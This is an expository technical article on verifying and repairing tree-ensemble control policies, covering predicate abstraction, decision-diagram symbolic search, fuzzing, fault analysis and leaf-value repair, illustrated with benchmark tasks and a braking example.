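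This argument fails if there are several real-valued conditions and the program checks each one separately, as the published encoding does. No state satisfies both $y-x=1$ and $y-x=2$, but one cell can contain states that satisfy the first and others that satisfy the second. The program may then draw an arrow that shouldn't exist. This can cause a false alarm, but it can't make an unsafe policy look safe.

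### Restricting the policy to applicable actions

Penalty trees also restrict the policy to applicable actions. Vinzent and Hoffmann had already handled this restriction for neural policies in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*. An action is often applicable if any one of several conditions holds. Running a separate query for each combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical, since five groups of three conditions each give 243 queries.

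Jain and colleagues instead add a switch for each condition, which Veritas can set freely. Turning on a switch activates the penalty trees for its condition, and one more tree gives a penalty if all the switches are off. Veritas can therefore avoid a penalty only by turning on a switch whose condition holds.

In one special case, $a$ is the only applicable action but can't lead to the abstract state in the query. Every action then has a penalty, so the penalties can cancel out and $a$ may still have the highest score. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues add a dummy action that always scores $Q_{\min}$, which no penalised action can beat.

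### How well the method works

Jain and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task. In Blocksworld, the policy rearranges stacks of blocks, and in Transport, it moves packages by truck. In Beluga, a simplified logistics problem from Airbus, aircraft parts arrive by plane, and the policy has to send them to a factory without knowing which part the factory will request next. It can store parts in racks, but a state in which all racks are full is unsafe. These three tasks use whole-number variables. The fourth uses real-valued variables and involves Turtlebot, the small wheeled robot from the first section.

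For the whole-number tasks, they ran a neural teacher from 5,000 random start states and trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees on its action values. They then simulated the ensembles from 10,000 start states and discarded any ensemble that reached an unsafe state. From the rest, they kept the random forest and the boosted ensemble with the highest rewards. Fidelity was close to 1.00 in almost all cases, and the ensembles matched their teachers' rewards and reached the goal about as often. The exception was Beluga, where a good policy was sometimes hard to learn.

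Schubert and Höller later ran the method again on the whole-number tasks. As in the original experiments, each policy had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory:

| Task | Policies | Trees per policy | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, smallest version | 10 | 5–20 | 2 to 7 seconds |
| Blocksworld, middle version | 4 | 5–20 | 19 seconds to 53 minutes |
| Blocksworld, largest version | 4 | 5–30 | 3.4 hours for one, no verdict for three |
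| Transport | 2 | 10 and 20 | 18 minutes for one, no verdict for the other |
| Transport with an extra variable | 4 | 5–10 | 8 to 12 seconds |
| Beluga, three versions | 6 | 5–30 | 5 to 26 seconds |

The extra variable in Transport counts the packages to the left of the truck, which makes it easier to learn a safe policy.

The method found 25 of the 30 policies safe and one unsafe, and was inconclusive on the other four. The share of safe policies is high partly because simulation had already removed the policies with obvious failures. The unsafe policy, a boosted ensemble for Transport, had passed this screening, so verification found a failure that the simulations had missed.

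The size of the ensemble doesn't predict the time well. A Beluga policy with 30 trees took 15 seconds, while a policy for the largest Blocksworld version with 5 trees of the same maximum depth got no verdict. Much of the difficulty comes from the environment, because the program may need many predicates to separate the states the policy can reach from those it can't.

These runs did not restrict the policy to applicable actions. If an unrestricted policy chooses an inapplicable action, it gets stuck, which is safe under the reach-avoid definition. A restricted policy would instead choose another action and continue, possibly into an unsafe state. A proof that the unrestricted policy is safe therefore doesn't cover the restricted one.

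### Comparison with other solvers and with neural teachers

Jain and colleagues also sent the transition queries to two general-purpose solvers, Z3 for logical constraints and Gurobi for mixed-integer programs. Gurobi was competitive with Veritas on the smallest Blocksworld tasks. In all other comparisons, Veritas was at least ten times faster.

The comparison with *nuXmv*, a general-purpose verification tool that offers several methods, was less one-sided. Policy predicate abstraction was faster in Blocksworld and mostly also in Transport. In Beluga and the version of Transport with the extra variable, the two were about equal without the restriction to applicable actions, and some nuXmv methods were faster with it. The best nuXmv method varied by task, so a user might have to try several. In Turtlebot, all nuXmv methods ran out of time or memory. nuXmv's version of predicate abstraction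 did so in every task, which suggests that much of the benefit of policy predicate abstraction comes from including the policy in the queries.

Tree ensembles were almost always faster to verify than their neural teachers, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases the program proved the trees safe, sometimes within seconds, but could not determine in 12 hours whether the teacher was safe. The one exception was the unsafe boosted ensemble for Transport, which took longer to verify than its teacher when the policy could also choose forbidden actions.

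### Safe trees from an unsafe teacher

For Turtlebot, Jain and colleagues used two neural policies from earlier work. The earlier researchers had checked only whether the robot ever drives forward when it is directly in front of an obstacle. One policy passed this check and the other failed. Jain and colleagues checked whether the robot ever drives into the obstacle when it starts a given number of steps away.

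For the policy that had passed and the trees trained on it, verification took the same time at every starting distance, because the program always found the same small reason for safety. For the other policy, verification time grew with the distance for the network and the boosted trees, but the forests remained quick to verify.

The network that had failed the earlier check does drive into the wall, but the trees trained to imitate it are safe because they rotate at the last step before the wall instead of driving forward. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged the trees to differ from the network. The difference could just as easily have made a safe policy unsafe, so a proof about the trees doesn't apply to the network they imitate.

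### Do trees offer a better trade-off?

Jain and colleagues suggest that tree ensembles often offer a better trade-off between quality and verifiability than neural networks on problems where full verification is realistic. Their results support this for the tasks they chose, since the trees performed about as well as their teachers and were much faster to verify.

But the choice of tasks favours the hypothesis. They left out a sliding-tile puzzle because neither networks nor trees learned to solve it reasonably well. In Transport, they couldn't train a good network by trial and error, so they wrote a policy by hand, trained a network to imitate it and then trained the trees to imitate the network. A policy simple enough to write by hand may also be unusually easy to express with a few trees.

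Jain and colleagues also selected the ensembles and networks differently. Among ensembles that earned the same reward, they preferred the smaller ones. They chose the networks for their reward and never tried to make them easier to verify. A fairer test would compare the most easily verified network with the most easily verified ensemble at each level of reward. The study also used different solvers, Veritas for trees and Marabou for networks, which may explain part of the difference.

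Trees have a disadvantage in methods that follow whole sets of states through time. Schilling and colleagues point out that a network typically chooses similar actions in similar states, so a set of nearby states tends to stay together. A tree can choose very different actions on the two sides of a threshold, and the program then has to split the set. I think the hypothesis is plausible for small tasks with discrete actions, which provide nearly all the evidence, but it remains open for other tasks.

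### Limits that apply even to a single tree

Schilling and colleagues prove that, if runs have no time limit, no program can decide reach-avoid safety for every system controlled by a decision tree. This holds even when each action only adds fixed amounts to the state variables.

We can see why by building a simple computer out of such a system. One state variable holds the current line of a program, and two others are counters. The tree tests the current line and whether a counter is zero. Each action moves to another line and adds 1 to a counter or subtracts 1 from it. Two counters are enough to carry out any computation. If we define the program's last line as unsafe, proving safety means proving that the program never finishes, and no general method can decide whether a program finishes.

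The construction needs counters that can grow without limit. In Jain and colleagues' whole-number tasks, every variable has a smallest and a largest value, so there are finitely many states and the question is decidable in principle. With a fixed number of steps, the problem that Schilling and colleagues study is also decidable, but it is *PSPACE-complete*. A program can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, but it is at least as hard as every NP-complete problem and probably harder. A single tree is an ensemble with one tree, so the problem can't be easier for ensembles in the worst case.

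In practice, the difficulty depends mainly on how often the set of reachable states crosses a threshold. If a tree has 10 leaves and every set splits into 10 parts at each of 30 steps, there are $10^{30}$ sets at the end. But often the whole set stays within one leaf, or within leaves with the same action. Schilling and colleagues needed less than seven minutes on a laptop to verify a tree with 177 nodes that steers a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. In earlier work on a neural controller for the same drone, other researchers had to split the start states into 16 groups, and each group took 10 to 59 minutes.

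A five-node cart-pole tree was proved safe for unlimited time. After a certain point the system reached no new states, so the program had already examined every state the system could reach. But a first attempt failed on a harder version, in which the pole starts hanging down.

Larger trees quickly exhaust the available memory. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six single trees for the pole task, with depths of 3 to 10 and near-perfect scores in simulation. The program could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it verified one for only 27 steps. All six passed the 10-step check that Bastani and colleagues had used for their trees.

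Simulation would be unlikely to reveal that one of these trees can fail. König and colleagues sampled 100 million start states, and the tree failed from 12 of them. At that rate, 1,000 test runs have about a 0.01% chance of including a failure.

König and colleagues then retrained trees from the states that led to failures. In the pole task, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree reached 200, and 40 of 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. They had more success with a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. In 53 of 60 runs, they produced a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted start.

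Their program encloses the reachable states in sets that can be slightly too large, so it can also raise false alarms. These were rare in the hill task. The researchers divided the start states into small regions, and 98.6% of the regions without a proof contained a start from which the car missed the goal.

### Every proof depends on a model of the environment

All these methods need a description of what each action does, and the proof holds only if the description is right. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that more complex requirements for robot policies typically make verification harder to scale and call for stronger assumptions about the environment and the policy.

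One way to allow for an imperfect model is to include more outcomes than can really occur. Turtlebot's sensor readings change in a non-linear way that the verification program can't represent exactly, so Jain and colleagues let each action lead to any outcome within certain limits. If the limits contain everything the real robot can do, a proof for the model also covers the robot. This also causes more false alarms, because the program may find a collision that could never happen to the real robot.

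The model also determines when the program checks for safety. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor that is inside its safe corridor at every time step but briefly leaves it in between. A proof that covers only the time steps would miss this, so their method also covers the time between decisions.

In the braking example, we proved that the vehicle is safe if it starts at a speed of 1 and a distance of at least 4 but less than 5. The proof assumed that braking always lowers the speed by 2. Suppose the road is wet and braking sometimes lowers it by only 1. From $d=4$ the vehicle goes to $d=3$ with a speed of 2, then brakes and reaches $d=1$ with a speed of 1. It brakes again and collides at $d=0$. From any starting distance above 4 in this range it still stops in time, so a simulation that picks the distance at random would almost certainly miss the failure. A verifier would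 find it, but only if the model included the wet road.

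## Can the exact set of states in which each action is chosen be computed?

We could write down the policy regions of the braking policy by hand because it has only eight output configurations. Most ensembles have far too many configurations for this to be practical. But if every state variable takes whole-number values between fixed limits, a program can compute each policy region exactly without going through the states one by one. Schubert and Höller do this with two methods. The *box method* goes through all the trees together and collects boxes, while the *diagram method* turns each tree into a graph and adds the graphs. They use the regions to prove that policies are safe, as an alternative to predicate abstraction.

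### Storing a set of states as a diagram

Both methods need a compact way to store large sets of states. Suppose the braking vehicle's speed is a whole number from 0 to 5, written with three binary digits (bits), so that 3 is 011, 4 is 100 and 5 is 101. The speed is at least 3 if the first bit is 1, or if the other two are both 1. A *binary decision diagram* (BDD) expresses such a condition as a graph in which each node tests one bit:

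- Test the first bit. If it is 1, the answer is yes. If it is 0, test the second bit.
- If the second bit is 0, the answer is no. If it is 1, test the third bit.
- If the third bit is 0, the answer is no. If it is 1, the answer is yes.

This diagram has three test nodes, whereas a tree that tests all three bits on every path has seven. The program reduces the tree to the diagram by merging identical parts and removing any test whose two branches lead to the same node. If all paths test the bits in the same fixed order, each set has exactly one reduced diagram. The program can therefore tell immediately whether two sets are equal, and a set is empty exactly when its diagram is just the answer "no". The program can also compute unions and intersections directly from the diagrams.

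The order in which a diagram tests the bits can greatly affect its size. A diagram that checks whether two 8-bit numbers are equal needs 24 test nodes if it alternates between the bits of the two numbers, but 765 if it tests all the bits of one number first. For some sets, every order gives a huge diagram.

An *algebraic decision diagram* (ADD) works the same way, but its paths can end in values other than yes and no, such as lists of scores.

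### Walking through the trees together

The box method starts at the top of every tree, with a box that contains all states. It picks a tree and compares the next test with the box. If the test's threshold cuts the box in two, the method continues with each part separately. Otherwise it follows the only possible branch. Once it establishes that the policy chooses the same action everywhere in the current box, it adds the box to that action's region.

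In the braking example, the program begins with Tree 1. For distances below 4, brake leads by 3. Go can gain at most 1 in each of the other two trees, so brake wins and the program can skip them. For distances of 4 or more, go leads by 2, but brake could gain a total of 4 in the other two trees, so the program continues with Tree 2. At speeds below 2, go's lead grows to 3, and brake can gain at most 2 in Tree 3, so go wins. At higher speeds the scores are tied at [2, 2], and the program must check all three leaves of Tree 3.

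It ends up with five boxes instead of eight. Two of them form the L-shaped region where the policy chooses brake. If distances are whole numbers from 0 to 10, this region contains 30 of the 66 states.

### When can the program stop?

The simplest stopping rule is to wait until the program has reached a leaf in every tree, which produces one box per output configuration. Schubert and Höller compare it with two rules that can stop earlier, and illustrate the difference with an example. The leaves reached so far add up to [10, −3], and two trees remain:

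| Remaining tree | Leaf values |
|---|---|
| A | [3, 5], [8, 5], [4, 2], [1, 8] |
| B | [6, 2], [−1, 4], [3, 4], [2, 7] |

One rule bounds each action's score separately. The first action scores at least 10 + 1 − 1 = 10, and the second at most −3 + 8 + 7 = 12. These ranges overlap, so the program has to continue.

The other rule, called *uncatchable leader*, bounds the difference between the two actions. The first action leads by 13. The second can gain at most 7 in tree A, from the leaf [1, 8], and at most 5 in tree B, from either [−1, 4] or [2, 7]. Its total gain is at most 12, so the first action wins in every case and the program can stop.

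The separate bounds fail because they take the −1 and the 7 in tree B from different leaves, although a state reaches only one of them. The bound on the difference is the margin bound from the section on proofs about single decisions, applied to a partly completed sum. For the action that leads so far, it is at least as tight as separate bounds. But the program checks only that action, so it can miss that another action is certain to overtake. If the totals are [1, 0] and one tree remains, with leaves [0, 5] and [0, 6], separate bounds show that the second action will win, while the program has to continue under the uncatchable-leader rule. The rule also needs more memory. For 20 actions, the program stores 400 differences at each node, while separate bounds need only 40 minimum and maximum values.

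Neither rule accounts for conflicts between trees. In the braking example, the program counted a possible gain of 2 for brake from a leaf in Tree 3 at speeds below 2, although that leaf requires a speed of at least 3. The rule still established the winner, but in other cases the program may continue after the winner is certain.

The benefit of stopping early varies. For a random forest of 10 trees in the middle version of Blocksworld, taking one test from each tree in turn, verification took 1,776 seconds with the simplest rule, 657 with separate bounds and 430 with the uncatchable leader. With the uncatchable leader, finishing one tree before starting the next took 1,176 seconds. But for a forest of 30 trees in the largest version, verification took 4,339 seconds with the simplest rule and 4,844 with the uncatchable leader. Checking for an uncatchable leader takes time at every step, and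 in this larger case it probably seldom allowed the program to stop much earlier.

### Adding the trees as diagrams

The diagram method turns each tree into an ADD whose terminal nodes hold the tree's leaf values. It adds these diagrams to get one whose terminal nodes hold the total score of each action, then replaces each list of scores with the highest-scoring action.

Take the braking policy at a distance of 4 or 5. Tree 1 always contributes [0, 2] there, so the result depends only on the speed:

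| Speed | Bits | Total scores | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 000, 001 | [0, 4] | go |
| 2 | 010 | [2, 3] | go |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 011, 100, 101 | [4, 2] | brake |

The summed diagram has three test nodes and three endings. Taking the argmax merges the two endings for "go", and the result is the earlier diagram for "speed at least 3", with "brake" for yes and "go" for no.

The idea comes from work on making random forests faster. In *Large Random Forests*, Gossen and Steffen (2019) combined all the trees of a forest into one diagram, so that a computer no longer has to go through each tree to classify an example. They point out that the program can pick the winning class only after all the trees are combined, because knowing which class wins in each half of a forest, but not by how many votes, isn't enough to tell which class wins overall.

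Their diagrams test thresholds instead of bits, so some paths contain contradictory conditions, such as a distance that is below 4 but not below 6. The method hardly worked for more than 100 trees unless the program removed such paths. With this step, a forest of 10,000 trees for a breast cancer dataset shrank from about 5.5 million nodes to 3,760. Schubert and Höller avoid these contradictions by testing bits, since each combination of bits stands for a single number.

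Until the argmax is taken, however, the diagram has to distinguish all states with different totals, even if the same action has the highest total in all of them. This can take too much memory. Naik and colleagues tried adding a whole ensemble into one diagram as a baseline for their method of counting sensitive cells. The baseline solved only 153 of their 3,194 queries, while their method, which splits the problem into parts, solved about ten times as many.

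One version of the diagram method puts a state into the region of every action with the maximum score, so a tied state belongs to several regions. Safety proofs remain valid because the search follows all the tied actions. But an auditor who wants to know which action the policy takes in a tied state has to apply the policy's tie-breaking rule.

### From regions to a safety proof

*Symbolic search* follows whole sets of states through time, storing each set as a BDD. The program also encodes every possible outcome of an action as a BDD, with one group of bits for the current state and another for the next. It begins with the set of all start states and repeats these steps:

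1. If the current set contains an unsafe state, report that the policy is unsafe.
2. Remove the goal states.
3. Intersect the set with each policy region, which divides it by the action the policy takes.
4. Apply all possible outcomes of each action to its part, and combine the results into the next set.

If the search finds no more new states and none of the states it has reached is unsafe, the policy is safe. This proof covers runs of any length, because there are finitely many states and the search has followed every run from the start states.

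Suppose the braking vehicle starts at a speed of 1 and a distance of 4 or 5. As before, a collision is unsafe and standing still in front of the obstacle is the goal. With states written as (distance, speed), the search runs as follows:

| Steps taken | Current set | Policy brakes in | Policy goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1), (5, 1) | none | both |
| 1 | (3, 2), (4, 2) | (3, 2) | (4, 2) |
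| 2 | (1, 0), (2, 3) | (2, 3) | none |
| 3 | collision | | |

The program removes (1, 0) because it is a goal state, but (2, 3) leads to a collision, so the policy is unsafe. If the vehicle can start only at a distance of 4, removing (1, 0) leaves the set empty, which proves that the policy is safe.

In this search, the program needs the policy regions only for the states in the current set. Schubert and Höller use this in an *incremental* version of the diagram method. In each round, the program simplifies each tree's diagram before adding the diagrams together. It may change a diagram's values for any state outside the current set if this makes the diagram smaller. After one step in the example, the current set contains only (3, 2) and (4, 2). Tree 2 gives [2, 0] for both states and Tree 3 gives [0, 1] for both, so their diagrams need no tests. Only Tree 1 still distinguishes the two states,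 so the summed diagram has two endings, [5, 1] and [2, 3].

The program has to repeat the addition in every round, but this seems to add little time. In the smallest version of Blocksworld, the search took up to 166 rounds, yet the incremental version needed 2 to 4 seconds in total, about the same as the versions that compute the regions once.

### Comparison with predicate abstraction

Schubert and Höller tested their methods on 30 policies that Jain and colleagues had used for predicate abstraction, and gave every method the same time and memory limits. The table gives the total time in seconds for the policies that best show the differences between methods. For the box method, it gives the time of the fastest of six versions.

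| Policy | Trees | Maximum depth | Box method | Incremental diagrams | Predicate abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, middle, boosted | 20 | 8 | no verdict | 138 | 3,153 |
| Blocksworld, middle, forest | 10 | 10 | 430 | 12 | 2,118 |
| Blocksworld, largest, boosted | 30 | 8 | no verdict | 1,459 | 12,140 |
| Blocksworld, largest, boosted | 20 | 8 | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
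| Blocksworld, largest, forest | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | no verdict |
| Blocksworld, largest, forest | 30 | 15 | 4,339 | no verdict | no verdict |
| Transport, boosted | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1,075 |
| Transport, forest | 20 | 15 | 3,472 | no verdict | no verdict |
| Beluga, largest, forest | 20 | 6 | no verdict | 4 | 26 |

The incremental version reached a verdict for 27 of the 30 policies, predicate abstraction for 26 and the box method for 25. Computing the diagrams once for all states worked for only 20. The incremental version solved only one more policy than predicate abstraction, so its main advantage over that method is speed on the harder policies. The box method and the incremental version together solved 29.

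The Blocksworld results are stronger evidence than the largest ratio in the table, 2 seconds against 1,075. That ratio comes from the unsafe Transport policy in the previous section, where a forward search finds the failure after a single step. The Blocksworld policies are safe, so the program had to follow every run to the end, which took 80 rounds for the middle version.

The box method and the diagram method fail on different policies. The two forests that only the box method could handle have 20 and 30 trees with depths of up to 15. Such forests can produce many different totals, which probably makes the summed diagrams too large. The box method avoids this problem because it stores only the winning action for each box. But it always computes the regions for all states, including those the policy never reaches. This may be why it gave no verdict on either policy for the largest Beluga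 task, even though one of the policies needed only a single round of search.

It is still unknown whether one boosted policy for the largest Blocksworld task can reach an unsafe state. The incremental search showed that it cannot do so within 28 steps. For the other three policies in that task, the search took 38, 74 and 79 rounds to finish, so a complete proof may have to cover many more than 28 steps.

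The restriction to whole numbers between fixed limits rules out tasks like Turtlebot. With real-valued variables, a program could still compute the policy regions by testing thresholds instead of bits, but the search would be a problem because the next distance depends on the exact distance and speed, not just on which side of each threshold they lie.

The experiments also did not restrict the policies to applicable actions. As we saw in the previous section, a proof for an unrestricted policy doesn't carry over to a restricted one. The diagram method could probably include the restriction by adding penalty trees before taking the argmax, but Schubert and Höller did not test this.

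### What an auditor gains from an explicit region

Once a program has built the diagram of a policy region, it can answer many questions quickly. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (2020) gives this as a reason for compiling a forest into a diagram before analysing it. For example, to check that the vehicle always brakes at distances below 4, the program intersects those states with the region of go and tests whether the result is empty. It can also compare two versions of a policy by intersecting the old region of brake with the new region of go, which gives every state where the new version no longer brakes.

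Counting the states in a region is easy too, because the program can work upwards from the endings and count each shared part only once. A law or contract can set a limit on an exact count. Naik and colleagues give the example of a regulator who allows a credit-scoring model to be sensitive to protected attributes in at most 1% of the input space. For a controller, such a share doesn't reflect how often the policy visits each state, and neither do the counts of sensitive cells.

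The incremental version computes regions that are correct only for the current set of states, so it doesn't produce a complete map of the policy. But if the program keeps the parts into which it divides each set, a completed search gives the exact set of reachable states in which the policy chooses each action, excluding the goal states where runs end. This map is often more useful for a safety audit than a complete one.

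A region can also help to explain single decisions. Ji and Darwiche convert random forests into decision graphs from which a program can list every sufficient reason for a decision and every smallest change that would alter it. In each of the 19 datasets they tested, altering a decision required changing fewer than two features on average. But a complete list can be too long to use. For a 16-tree forest that classifies radar signals, each decision had 761 sufficient reasons on average.

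The number of trees is a poor predictor of a diagram's size. Ji and Darwiche list the sizes of ADDs from earlier work on random forests with a maximum depth of 4. One forest of 100 trees produced a diagram with 3 nodes, while another of 15 trees produced one with 33.9 million. Their own method can describe the 15-tree forest exactly with a circuit of "and" and "or" operations that has about 2,200 nodes. However, it is hard in general to tell whether such a circuit describes an empty set, so much of the computation remains after the circuit is built.

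A diagram that a program handles easily may still be unreadable for a person. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) note that a simple condition such as "temperature at most 19" takes at least five tests on bits. They compared ways of representing controllers originally given as tables of states and actions. For a Blocksworld controller with 1,124 states, the diagram that tests bits had 4,043 test nodes, which made it longer than the table. A decision tree had 617, and a diagram that tests thresholds had 796.

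Sharing parts of a diagram sometimes reduces its size much more. For a controller that heats ten rooms, a tree with 8,648 tests became a threshold diagram with 344. That is still too many for a person to take in at once, so in practice an auditor would query the program or look at one part of a region at a time. At distances of 4 and 5, for example, the braking policy chooses brake exactly when the speed is at least 3.

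## Can a wrong decision be corrected without retraining?

If a test or a failed proof shows that a policy is unsafe, retraining it may introduce different mistakes. Bastani and colleagues manually repaired a tree policy that lost at Pong and named automatic repair as an open direction. In a tree ensemble, a program can correct a decision by changing a few of the leaf values that the policy sums. But it must first find the wrong decision, because most of the decisions in a run that ends in a collision may be fine.

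### Which decision was the mistake?

Here is a run of the braking policy that includes the collision from (8, 3), with states written as (distance, speed):

| State | Policy's choice | Next state | Could the vehicle still avoid a collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | go | (8, 3) | yes |
| (8, 3) | go | (5, 4) | yes, by braking |
| (5, 4) | brake | (1, 2) | no |
| (1, 2) | brake | collision | no |

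A state is *safe* if some policy starting there can avoid every unsafe state, whatever the outcomes of its actions. A *fault* is a decision by the policy in a safe state that has at least one outcome from which safety can no longer be guaranteed. The fault here is the decision to go at (8, 3), because the vehicle could still have stopped at (4, 0) if it had braked. The decision to brake at (5, 4) is not a fault, because going would also have ended in a collision.

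*Debugging a Policy* (2022) had already argued that a failure counts against a policy only if another policy could have done better. It called a state a bug if the policy fails from there and another policy could do better. Both (10, 2) and (8, 3) are bugs, since the policy crashes from either one and the crash was avoidable. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the search to single decisions. If a car accelerates towards a wall, it may pass through dozens of bug states, but the fault is the decision to accelerate.

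As in the safety proofs, probabilities don't count, so even a tiny risk makes a decision a fault if a safe action was available. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of crossing a road at the risk of being hit by a meteorite. If crossing is the only way to reach the goal, correcting this "fault" makes the policy useless. Their method is meant for users who want safety wherever possible, even if the goal becomes harder to reach.

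### Fuzzing

To find faults, a program first needs runs that end badly. Random simulation rarely produces them if the policy is fairly good. If a failure takes ten unlucky outcomes in a row, each with probability one half, only about one run in a thousand will fail this way.

*Fuzzing* makes unlucky outcomes more likely. The policy still chooses the actions, but the program picks the outcomes, favoring those closest to an unsafe state. Jain and colleagues measure closeness by how far the variables are from meeting the failure condition. For the vehicle, this is the distance to the obstacle.

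Suppose braking on a wet road lowers the speed by either 1 or 2. Braking at (3, 2) then leads to (1, 1) or (1, 0), which are equally close to the obstacle. The program breaks such ties by looking further ahead. One step later, a vehicle at (1, 1) will have crashed, while one at (1, 0) will still be standing there, so the program picks (1, 1).

Jain and colleagues ran each version of their fuzzer 1,000 times per task on neural policies. Where actions had several possible outcomes, guided fuzzing found many more unsafe runs than random choice, except in Blocksworld, where no version found any. The version with unlimited lookahead found the most unsafe runs but took by far the longest.

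### Fault analysis

The next step is to go through an unsafe run backwards and decide whether each state is safe. Working backwards saves effort because, by the time the program gets to (5, 4), it has already found (1, 2) unsafe and only has to check what happens if the vehicle goes instead. When an action can have several outcomes, a run can contain more than one fault, because a risky action may happen to turn out well and the policy may choose another one later.

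To confirm a fault, the program has to prove that the state is safe and that one of the possible next states is unsafe. The first proof is often quick. *TarjanSafe*, the most effective of the algorithms that Jain and colleagues tried, searches for a safe policy by following one action after another. From (8, 3) it could try braking until it reaches (4, 0), where braking leads back to (4, 0). A cycle without unsafe states is enough to prove safety, since the vehicle could stay in it forever. Proving that a state is unsafe takes longer, because the program has to rule out every way of staying safe.

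TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. Jain and colleagues also measured how many decisions would have to change to make a state safe. At (8, 3), more than one has to change, because the vehicle must brake both there and at (4, 2). If it brakes at (8, 3) and then follows the old policy, it goes at (5, 1) and (4, 2), reaches (2, 3) and crashes.

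### An exponential worst case

Schmalz and Jain (2026) prove in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* that TarjanSafe can take time exponential in the number of states. This happens because it can't mark a state on a cycle as safe until it has checked the whole cycle. If it reaches the same state by another path in the meantime, it explores everything beyond that state again.

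In the example, each layer has two states. Every action can lead to either state in the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the start. With 30 layers there are only 62 states but more than a billion paths, and TarjanSafe follows every one.

Their replacement, *iPI*, explores each state at most once per pass. If it meets a state again during that pass, it provisionally treats the state as safe. This can be wrong, so iPI repeats the pass until it finds no further unsafe states or finds that the start state is unsafe. Every pass except the last marks at least one more state as unsafe, so there are at most as many passes as states. The running time is at most proportional to $bmn$, where $n$ is the number of states, $m$ the number of state-action pairs and $b$ the largest number of outcomes of an action.

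A third algorithm works backwards from all the unsafe states and is faster still in the worst case, taking time proportional to $bm$. But it ran out of memory on the test problems, which have too many unsafe states to list.

On the earlier test problems, iPI and TarjanSafe took about the same time. On a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly past obstacles indefinitely, iPI scaled exponentially better at confirming that states are safe. Most of the earlier problems did not expose the weakness that iPI removes. iPI doesn't make fault analysis easy in general, however, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

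### Changing the leaf values

For each listed fault, the simplest repair is to add a penalty tree that rules out the wrong action in that exact state. This corrects all of the listed faults, but the ensemble grows by one tree per fault, and the policy still chooses the wrong action in neighbouring states with the same problem.

Cascioli and colleagues instead keep the trees and change their leaf values. Write $\nu'_l[a]$ for the new value of action $a$ in leaf $l$. Their program minimises the total change,

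$$\sum_{l}\sum_{a}\bigl|\nu'_l[a]-\nu_l[a]\bigr|,$$

on the condition that for every fault, consisting of a state $s_i$ and a wrong action $a_i$, some other applicable action gets a higher score:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nu'_{l_m(s_i)}[a_i]\;<\;\max_{a\in A(s_i),\;a\neq a_i}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nu'_{l_m(s_i)}[a].$$

The tests in the trees stay the same, so each faulty state still reaches the same leaves. The scores are therefore sums of unknown leaf values, which a mixed-integer linear solver can handle. If there are several alternatives to the wrong action, the program adds a yes-or-no variable for each and requires at least one to win.

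Changing a leaf's value can help correct a fault only if some faulty state reaches it, so the program omits all other leaves. An ensemble of 20 trees with a depth of 5 has up to 640 leaves, but a single faulty state reaches only 20 of them, one per tree.

The condition rules out the wrong action but doesn't specify the right one. With three or more actions, the new choice may also be wrong, and the program then has to find and correct that error too.

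### Repairing the braking policy

At (8, 3) the scores for [brake, go] are [2, 3], so brake needs just over 1 more. The state reaches one leaf in each of the three trees, and we can add 1.01 to the brake value in any of those leaves. The table compares these three repairs with a penalty tree. It covers the 66 states with whole-number distances from 0 to 10 and speeds from 0 to 5. The original policy has 12 faults if a run may start in any of these states.

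| Repair | New leaf value | Total change | Decisions changed | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1, $d$ of 4 or more | [1.01, 2] | 1.01 | 22 | 0 |
| Tree 2, $v$ of 2 or more | [3.01, 0] | 1.01 | 22 | 0 |
| Tree 3, $d$ of 6 or more | [1.01, 1] | 1.01 | 20 | 2 |
| Penalty tree for (8, 3) | [0, −8] | no leaf changed | 1 | 11 |

All three leaf repairs correct the decision at (8, 3) with the same size of change, but they don't produce equally safe policies. If we change Tree 3, the vehicle brakes at (8, 3), goes at (5, 1) and reaches (4, 2). The changed leaf doesn't cover that state, so the vehicle goes again and crashes. If we change Tree 1 or Tree 2, the vehicle brakes at (4, 2) and stops at (2, 0).

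The solver minimises the total change in the leaf values, not the change in behaviour, so these repairs are tied. Lowering the go value by 1.01 in any one of the three leaves, or splitting that reduction between them, gives the same total. But if the program includes both faults from the start, the smallest repair has to use Tree 1 or Tree 2. Both faulty states reach the same leaf in each of those trees, so one change corrects both. In Tree 3 they reach different leaves, and changing both would double the total.

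A small numerical change can also change good decisions. Of the 22 decisions that change with Tree 1 or Tree 2, 12 were faults, and in another five states a collision was already unavoidable. In the remaining five, such as (10, 2), going was safe, and the vehicle now brakes unnecessarily.

The repaired policy has no faults for whole-number states, but it still has some for states in between. At $d=4$ and $v=1.5$ it goes, reaches $d=2.5$ with a speed of 2.5, and hits the obstacle on the next step even though it brakes. Braking immediately would have stopped it at $d=2.5$.

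### When new leaf values aren't enough

Sometimes no choice of leaf values corrects all the faults. Suppose a level crossing lies at distances of 8 or more, so the vehicle must not stand still there. After any of the three leaf repairs, the vehicle brakes at (10, 2) and stops at (8, 0), on the crossing. The policy must now go at (10, 2) and brake at (8, 3), but both states reach the same leaf in every tree, so they always have the same scores.

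Cascioli and colleagues solve this by adding a tree that separates the conflicting states, for example by testing whether the distance $d$ is below 9. All its leaf values start at 0, so adding it changes no decisions. The solver can then set the leaf for $d < 9$ to [1.01, 0] and keep all other leaf values unchanged.

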